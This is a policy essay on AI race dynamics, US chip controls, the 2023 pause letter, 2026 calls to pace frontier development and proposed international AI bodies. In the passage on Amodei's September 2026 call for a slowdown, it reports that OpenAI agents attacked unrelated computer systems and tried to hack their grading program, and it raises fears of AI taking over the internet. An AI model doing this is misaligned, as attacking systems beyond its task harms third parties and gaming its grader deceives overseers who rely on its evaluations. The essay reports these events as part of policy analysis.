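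Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had chaired a US commission on AI and national security, was more open to rules than Andreessen and wanted the industry to agree on guardrails quickly. But he told the Australian Financial Review in April 2023 that he opposed a six-month pause because it would simply benefit China. Andreessen's case is largely about Chinese motives and how terrible it would be to lose, while Schmidt's objection also depends on China having been close enough for six months to matter.

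Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board, disputed that premise with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, which Foreign Affairs also published that June. They argued that Chinese language models were well behind the best American ones, and that their developers relied heavily on foreign research and American chips. Censorship also held Chinese companies back, because they had to worry about what their chatbots might say about politics. Chinese regulators were already writing stricter rules for such systems than any in force in the United States. The three writers concluded that the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead.

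They were right about the position in 2023. Chinese developers took until 2024 to match GPT-4 on common tests, and by then American developers had advanced further. The gap then narrowed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, about four months after OpenAI first showed a model of that kind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by 3 December 2026 the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

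The three-month estimate comes from benchmark scores. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so their lead may be larger. Still, most of the lead that Toner, Xiao and Ding relied on has gone. A three-month lead would leave time for a few weeks of compulsory testing, but not for a six-month American pause.

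Their claim that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese laboratories has held up better. It applies if those laboratories advance partly by building on American work or by training on the outputs of American models, though the size of the effect is uncertain. A laboratory that only copies can never overtake the leader, but DeepSeek has published methods of its own, and a laboratory that can catch up within months could probably keep advancing if the leader stopped.

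China wants to lead in AI, but the evidence is mixed on whether it prioritises reaching superintelligence first. In 2017 its government set a goal of making the country a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, which fits Andreessen's picture. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his aim is human-level general AI. But the government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focused on using AI throughout industry and public services. The same month Schmidt, writing with Selina Xu in The New York Times, worried that Silicon Valley was fixated on superhuman AI while China concentrated on putting existing AI to use.

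Schmidt also came to see dangers in trying to win outright. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper, he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argued against an American crash programme to build superintelligence, warning that a rival who feared permanent defeat might sabotage the programme before it finished. The matrix above leaves out sabotage. If the runner-up can wreck the leader's data centres, racing alone is worth much less than 4.

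### Chip controls and trust

The United States already had a policy of staying ahead before 2023. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. In October the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules covered chips that exceeded set levels of both computing power and the speed at which chips exchange data.

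Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with versions for China that computed as fast but exchanged data more slowly. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test, which brought those chips under export controls too. Nvidia then produced the much weaker H20. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and in December agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200. Nearly a year later, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. He thought Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they wanted to build their own chips, which he believed were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

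Chinese companies also got computing power by renting it from data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

The controls have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had adapted to comply with the first rules. But Liang said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

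A supporter of restraint could welcome a longer lead, because in the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman it lets the leader be more careful. But the leader's safety level in the model is the lead divided by enmity, so a policy that doubles both leaves safety unchanged. A longer lead also improves safety only if the leader spends the extra time on precautions, and Andreessen would rather spend it on getting further ahead.

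The Chinese government sees the controls as hostile. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression", using "containment" in the Cold War sense that Suleyman rejects. Amodei and Altman called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, and Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that many in China took it as another attempt to protect the American lead. Amodei had asked for both a speed limit shared with China and continued limits on selling it chips. Brosi Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called this "self-serving editorializing" from a company whose lead was shrinking. Two months later, in its editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), the state newspaper China Daily accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI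 while restricting high-tech exports.

The suspicion is reasonable, because if both countries slowed by the same amount, the country in front would stay in front, and a country short of chips would give up its chance to catch up. If only American companies slowed, China would gain. So the terms matter, and a Chinese negotiator would probably want something in return for accepting second place. Access to chips is the obvious offer. The chip controls therefore have some bargaining value, but only if the United States is willing to relax them in return for restraint, and in November it was tightening them.

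### From Woodside to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. They agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had much to gain from letting an AI system launch its missiles, so the agreement was easy to reach and required neither to give up an advantage. It included no way to verify compliance.

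President Trump's return to office brought a long gap in US-China talks on AI safety. According to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed to new talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give the US valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials have a reason to say little if they expect the US to use the talks this way.

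Neither government wanted to slow down. On 14 September 2026, ten days before the leaders met again, Trump posted that the only guardrail the United States needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that "Whoever wins AI, wins!" The same day, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". In terms of the two-player example, both sides were talking as if the risk were low and the prize high. Inspections cannot solve this problem, because a government that thinks racing is safe will race even if it trusts its rival.

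The two governments had nevertheless started to talk about AI. China's commerce ministry announced that they had held a first dialogue on it during trade negotiations in the United States that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Tariffs and investment were also on the agenda. Combining these subjects gives officials more to trade with, but a quarrel over tariffs could also stop the talks on AI.

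At the White House on 24 and 25 September, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, which refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by November", and the Chinese text, which refers to an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November". Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the American name does not mean that the talks are about systems more capable than people.

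Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but valued AI too highly as a competitive tool to take aggressive action together (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA had told Forlini before the summit that the two sides still lacked a baseline agreement on which models to test and how.

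The November round was supposed to make progress on such details. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what people close to the Chinese negotiators hoped for. They wanted shared definitions of a "major risk" and a serious loss of control. They also wanted rules for the incident channel that set out which events each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a side fails to report. Finally, they wanted China to have a full part in discussions of AI governance and more countries to be heard.

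Bessent described a similar agenda in a speech on 10 November, reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), it was still not publicly known a week later who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

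Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new rule on rented chips took effect. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

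It is unclear whether the planned round of the dialogue took place. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks the next day mentions a session, an exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the two countries should discuss next, still described the round as due that month. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails, but neither Xinhua nor Bessent described an agreement in those terms.

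Bessent did announce one result, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement, which covered a single decision, but it is much vaguer. An army could satisfy it by having an officer approve a target list that an AI system drew up. Bessent's own wording also shifted between "any military decisions" and major operations. Xinhua reported only Xi's general remark about human control. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

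The pledge also does not address the race itself. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview insisted that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

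## Pausing or stopping frontier development

Even without a deal between the US and China, the few companies developing frontier AI could agree among themselves to pause. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asked them to do so in an open letter dated 22 March 2023. The letter reached the press a week later, and on 29 March Fortune (2023) noted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented.

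### What the letter asked for

The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Under the proposal, companies could keep selling their existing systems and making them more accurate and reliable.

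During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit the work. Any system that followed the protocols would have to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help governments set up specialised regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, fund safety research and make companies liable for harm.

The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Two days after the first press reports, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) suggested a limit on the compute used in a training run. But OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so other developers would have had to guess the limit.

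It was also unclear what would end the pause. The Future of Life Institute admitted that the work it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that a pause would build the political will for the rest. Taken strictly, the letter implied a pause with no foreseeable end, because nobody in 2023 could have proved beyond a reasonable doubt that a model stronger than GPT-4 was safe. Most people nevertheless discussed it as a six-month delay. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, according to the institute.

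### Yudkowsky's demand for an indefinite halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but would not save anyone.

He believed that the danger would begin when AI became smarter than people, and that a laboratory might cross that line without noticing. If that happened under the conditions of 2023, he expected everyone on Earth to die. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one, so they would have to get the first attempt right. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, about 30 years, which is far longer than a six-month pause.

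Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large computing clusters, track every graphics chip sold and cap the compute anyone could use for training, lowering the cap over the years as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

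Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. He replied that he meant conventional attacks, and that countries should be willing to carry them out even if the other side threatened nuclear retaliation. He acknowledged that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent for going further. He didn't expect governments to adopt the plan.

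Yudkowsky's conclusion depends heavily on his near-certainty about extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 5%, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers, would have to weigh it against the chance that an airstrike on a nuclear power starts a war. But he openly acknowledged that a moratorium covering every country needs some way to deal with a country that refuses, which the Future of Life Institute's letter passed over.

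### Five premises

A convincing case for a pause has to establish that:

1. training stronger models is dangerous enough to justify stopping;
2. all the leading developers would stop;
3. people would use the time to make later models safer;
4. progress would not build up during the pause and then arrive all at once;
5. the added safety would be worth the benefits lost or delayed.

Critics in 2023 objected to all of these proposals. Some doubted that the danger was real, while others thought the letter focused on the wrong dangers.

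### The wrong harms?

The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, as evidence of the risks. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors publicly rejected the letter within days. They argued that the harms came from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power. They wanted rules requiring companies to disclose how they built their systems and answer for the results.

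Narayanan and Kapoor made a related criticism in their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*. For each danger in the letter, they named one they considered more real. The letter warned of machines flooding society with propaganda, for example, but they were more worried about people relying on chatbots that make mistakes.

The Future of Life Institute replied that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive", and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and other rules on existing systems. That is a fair defence of the institute but a weaker one of the pause, because halting the training of bigger models would not have helped people whom GPT-4 had already misled or whose work had gone into its training data. The letter also asked for liability, audits and new regulators, which might have helped them, and the two sides agreed more on these measures than on the pause.

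### Would everyone stop?

Ng and LeCun discussed the letter in an online broadcast on 7 April 2023. Ng thought a pause was unrealistic unless governments imposed it, and that halting a technology they did not understand would be terrible innovation policy. The signatories had compared AI to human cloning, which society had restrained. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that a halt would work for AI, because language models were becoming cheaper and many people already knew how to build them. Others, including Schmidt, made the race argument about China.

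The Future of Life Institute answered that very few companies could train such models and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. It also suspected that the companies wanted to pause but felt unable to do so alone, so a joint public commitment would relieve the pressure on all of them.

The institute was right in 2023 that others could not catch up in six months, since Chinese developers did not match GPT-4 until 2024. Its precedent for voluntary restraint was less convincing. In the 1970s biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, then agreed at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, on rules for resuming them. But the biologists were mostly academics, who could wait a year without losing customers to a rival.

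At the Bletchley summit that November, participants in the roundtable on loss of control were still discussing "potentially even a pause in" some aspects of frontier development, according to the UK government's summary. The aim would be to let people enjoy existing AI while researchers worked on safety. Participants thought a pause's value would depend on whether governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round it.

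### What would people do with the time?

Amodei did not sign the 2023 letter and still thinks a pause then "made little sense". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what anyone would have done with the extra months. He compares studying the models of 2023 for alignment problems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. LeCun had similarly argued in the April broadcast that it was too early to make human-level AI safe when nobody had a workable design for it.

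The objection is strong for technical research, because much of the evidence about how models resist oversight or recognise tests comes from systems that did not exist in 2023. But the signatories also wanted time for regulation. Legislators did not need a stronger model to start writing a law on audits or liability, and more than three years later Congress still has not passed one.

Some of the safety work went ahead without a pause. Within six months of the letter, seven companies had made safety commitments at the White House and Anthropic had published its scaling policy. Neither came close to ensuring safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", and nobody can say how much more progress the companies would have made if they had stopped training.

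### Would progress pile up?

During a pause, companies could keep buying chips and researchers could keep improving algorithms. When it ended, developers could use the extra chips and better algorithms in one enormous training run. Specialists call this unused capacity an "overhang". Nora Belrose, a researcher at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, made this argument in a September 2023 essay, "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire". Gradual progress gives people a chance to find the flaws in each model before the next one arrives, and a sudden jump would take that chance away.

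A rough calculation suggests that the jump after a six-month pause would have been small. If training budgets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, as Cottier and colleagues found, and better algorithms double what each unit of compute can do each year, a developer's effective resources grow 4.8-fold a year, or about 2.2-fold in six months. By comparison, GPT-4 used around 67 times as much compute as OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-3.

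Over a ten-year pause, however, growth of 4.8-fold a year would multiply resources about 6.5 million times. Companies would be unlikely to keep buying chips they could not use, but better algorithms alone could still produce about a 1,000-fold increase if they continued to improve at the same rate. This is why Yudkowsky wanted to shut down the computing clusters and keep lowering the ceiling on computing power used for training. His plan would limit the overhang while it lasted, but it would also make cheating or a collapse of the agreement more dangerous.

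Even a large overhang would not take developers further than they would have got without a pause. The danger is a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends, which governments could make smaller by raising the limit on training compute gradually. The letter offered a starting point for such a plan when it quoted an OpenAI statement about agreeing "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models".

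### What would be lost?

Ng saw new uses of AI in education, health care and food, and thought better models would help many people. LeCun accepted rules for products but not for research, and compared opposition to AI with the Catholic Church's resistance to the printing press. The signatories replied that society could enjoy a long "AI summer" with the systems it already had.

The only loss from a six-month pause would be that each later benefit arrives up to six months late. If companies could then catch up quickly by using their stored chips and ideas, the delay would be shorter. Anyone who expects a large jump in capabilities after a pause should therefore expect smaller losses from the delay itself.

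A halt lasting decades would do far more harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a great many people would die during a 30-year halt who could have been saved. Yudkowsky was willing to consider an exception for AI trained only on biology, but would have dropped it if it complicated the agreement.

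### From a pause to a prohibition

The companies did not stop developing frontier models. In April 2023 Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but in May Google announced that it was training Gemini to compete with GPT-4. Musk, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, launched xAI in July.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, who had not signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, signed the statement, as did Bengio. The institute has counted 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as for the 2023 letter.

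The statement sets two conditions instead of a fixed period, so it avoids Yudkowsky's complaint that six months is too short. It also does not restrict weaker AI. But no developer can know before a training run whether it will produce superintelligence, so governments would need a measurable limit somewhere below that level to enforce the prohibition. The statement does not suggest one, or specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

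### The calls of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatories at its launch on 28 July 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

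The employees feared that once AI could do AI research, its abilities would grow faster than people could understand or control them. They wanted governments and companies to have "the option to buy time", which no company or country could safely take alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This supports the Future of Life Institute's 2023 suspicion that many people in the industry would welcome a slowdown if their rivals joined it. Lawfare quotes one leading developer's written expectation that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if others at the frontier verifiably did the same.

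Amodei went further on 12 September and called for a slowdown, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and in the Hugging Face incident a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

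PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the warnings were running into "political intransigence in Washington". Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", and Sacks called the alarm a political ploy. According to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026), Sacks suggested that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation, which had drawn attention to the issue, was "orchestrated". That theory does not explain why more than a thousand employees of competing companies had signed a similar appeal in July.

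Sacks later called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). This is a more serious criticism, since an equal slowdown would protect a leading company's position just as it would a leading country's. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant that nobody would have to fall behind, but a company trying to catch up could reasonably see the plan as an attempt to keep it behind.

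The White House preferred a voluntary arrangement. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that on 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

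### The antitrust suit

Competition law creates a problem that received little attention in 2023. Competing companies are generally not allowed to agree to hold back their products, and Felstead (2025) later warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny might deter even beneficial cooperation on safety.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, and that subscribers would get less for their money. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

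The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down by its own choice, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. To win, they will have to show that the executives did more than express the same opinion on the same day.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety discussions, but Altman thought the companies could begin without one. Huamani reported that Republican senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. A pause required by law would avoid the problem, so the government moratorium, the 2023 letter's fallback, is legally simpler than the voluntary agreement its signatories preferred.

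### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic next took a step that the plaintiffs would allow. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed training its next model. The announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), said pre-training would be delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

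In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of the six-week delay using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the model, because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate. The result supports the overhang objection, since most of the progress that a pause in pre-training seems to prevent arrives soon afterwards anyway. But the estimate covers only the timing of capabilities. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be far more useful than a three-day slowdown alone.

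### Pacing compared with the 2023 pause

Supporters of a pause in 2023 wanted developers to stop training models above a certain level for a set time. Pacing, which Amodei writes "does not mean halting model training", would limit how fast abilities grow. Companies would take long enough over each model to align and safeguard it, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In November Amodei still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

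A steady limit carries less risk of a sudden jump in capabilities than a pause, because it has no end date on which every company starts a giant training run at once. It also gives researchers stronger models to study while it is in force. But it is harder to define and check than a stop, because experts may disagree about whether a company took "adequate time" over its safeguards, while an inspector can show that a company broke a stop by finding a banned training run.

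What is slowed down matters more than how long the delay lasts. Anthropic has a 14-day wait before a new model may help to build the next. Lifland estimates that repeating this wait for every model while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for a law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from one group's model, with wide uncertainty, but the comparison is plausible because a waiting period slows the research itself.

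Several companies now support conditions on further development. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI's leaders want laboratories to prove their safety measures before they build smarter systems. If regulators set a high standard of proof, that rule could stop training for longer than the proposed six-month pause that companies ignored in 2023.

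Others want a pause. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China allows. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

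## International bodies for AI: the designs of 2023

If several countries agree to slow AI development, somebody has to set the limits and respond when a country breaks them. In 2023 researchers and companies proposed international bodies to do this and more modest jobs, such as summarising the science. They all started from the view that national rules leave a gap.

### The gap between national rules

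Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national regulation might fail to protect even the country that adopts it. Suppose Canada bans models that help people write malicious software. A Canadian hospital is hardly safer if such models are still sold or free to download elsewhere.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, also worried that a government might loosen regulation to help its own AI companies, and that other governments might then feel they had to match it. But companies under strict rules want their foreign competitors to face the same costs. This is thought to be one reason American industry supported the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

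Far fewer countries built advanced models than used them. Trager and colleagues reproduced figures for 2022 in which the United States accounted for 16 significant machine learning systems, the United Kingdom for eight and China for three. No other country had more than two. An agreement among a few governments could therefore have covered most frontier development, but protection against the misuse of finished models needed many more countries. Small groups can agree faster, so a body meant to oversee development could probably be set up sooner than one meant to prevent misuse.

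### Four models

Ho and colleagues, who included Bengio and staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, listed the jobs an international body might do and grouped them into four models.

A Commission on Frontier AI would convene experts to assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. Its main precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. The commission could only publish its findings, so states would risk little by joining and would gain expertise. Its main weakness was the shortage of research to review. For a recent IPCC assessment, 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers, and no comparable body of research existed on advanced AI. When there is little research, experts nominated by governments can more easily argue for national interests. Ho and colleagues doubted that a commission with broad political representation would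 reach a consensus, and thought that less formal panels might respond faster.

An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres. Members might get access to AI models or computing power, and outsiders might face import restrictions. International standards take a long time to negotiate, which is a serious problem for this design. A model at the frontier when the talks begin may be outdated and widely available when they end. More intrusive monitoring would also make agreement harder.

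A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced models and share them with countries that could not afford their own, much as the alliance Gavi does with vaccines. Access would give countries a reason to join, and the Collaborative could limit it to those that accepted safety rules. But a model good enough to attract members might also be dangerous, and each new user would add to the risk of theft or misuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, runs a bank of reactor fuel that is unsuitable for bombs without further enrichment. Nobody has a similarly reliable way to remove the dangerous abilities from a general-purpose model.

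The fourth model, an AI Safety Project, resembles CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics. It would give leading researchers large amounts of computing power and access to companies' models so that they could work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. States would join to share in the results. The project would depend on developers handing sensitive models to outsiders, and it could draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most dangerous systems. The comparison with CERN is weak on this point because companies already own the best machines in AI, while no company wanted to own the one CERN's members built.

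### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues worked out one kind of standards body in detail, an International AI Organization that would certify a country after checking that it had adopted agreed minimum rules and could enforce them. In one version of the rules, a country would require licences for training runs above 10^24 operations, for the companies that carry them out, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would inspect their own countries' companies, so an American developer's secrets would stay with American officials. Countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to do the monitoring.

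The organisation could not punish anyone itself, but its members would pass laws against importing goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. In the strictest version, a country must have such import laws to be certified. Governments often want others to bear the cost of sanctions, but under this rule a government that did not take part would risk losing its own certificate.

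Trager and colleagues borrowed the idea mainly from aviation and shipping. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee their airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses countries against the same standards and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country falls short. Ports can also turn away or detain ships from countries that fail to meet international shipping rules.

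Suppose a medium-sized country has one AI developer and several large data centres, and its government refuses to license them. The design would then work as follows:

1. The organisation audits the country and withholds certification.
2. Members ban the developer's model. They also ban products from other local firms that used it, such as a carmaker that wrote its software with the model's help.
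3. Members stop exporting advanced chips to the country. Its data centres keep running but have trouble expanding or replacing worn-out equipment.
4. Exporters who are losing sales press the government to give way. It can adopt the rules and, if it has no inspectors, ask the organisation to supply them.
5. If the government still refuses, the developer keeps its home market and whatever trade it can do with other uncertified countries.

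The second step is much harder for AI than for aircraft. Airport officials can check where a plane is registered, but customs officers cannot tell which model wrote the software in a car's brakes. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that software is harder to control than physical goods. A developer could also give its model away online, where an import ban would do little to stop it. The ban might therefore hurt the carmaker more than the developer whose model caused the concern. The chip ban targets the developer more directly, since it limits what the developer can train next.

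If the United States refused to take part, members would have to give up American models and everything made with them, and most of the advanced chips they could withhold are American designs. Under the strictest version, any member that kept trading with the United States would risk its own certificate. Trager and colleagues warned that if a few key markets left, the agreement might weaken or collapse. The threat of exclusion works when the excluded country has more to lose than the members do. The design could extend an agreement between the United States and China to the rest of the world, but it could not force either country to make one.

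A government could also move a project under military control, because the design covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues left out military systems because private companies led the field and arms control is slow. That was reasonable as a first step, but it lets the states with the most to hide avoid oversight.

They took encouragement from the record of similar bodies. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded its international organisation, and 23 in 2019, with thousands of times as many passengers. But aircraft also improved, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. The speed of the negotiations is more relevant to AI. It took 52 governments about a month to agree on the convention that created the aviation body. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a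 few major players could begin without waiting for everyone else.

### An inspectorate for superintelligence

Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the best-known proposal of the year. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published on 22 May, called for "something like an IAEA" to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, restrict the release of models, and set security requirements. Companies below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The three men also suggested that the leading projects might merge into one run by governments, or agree to limit the yearly growth in capabilities.

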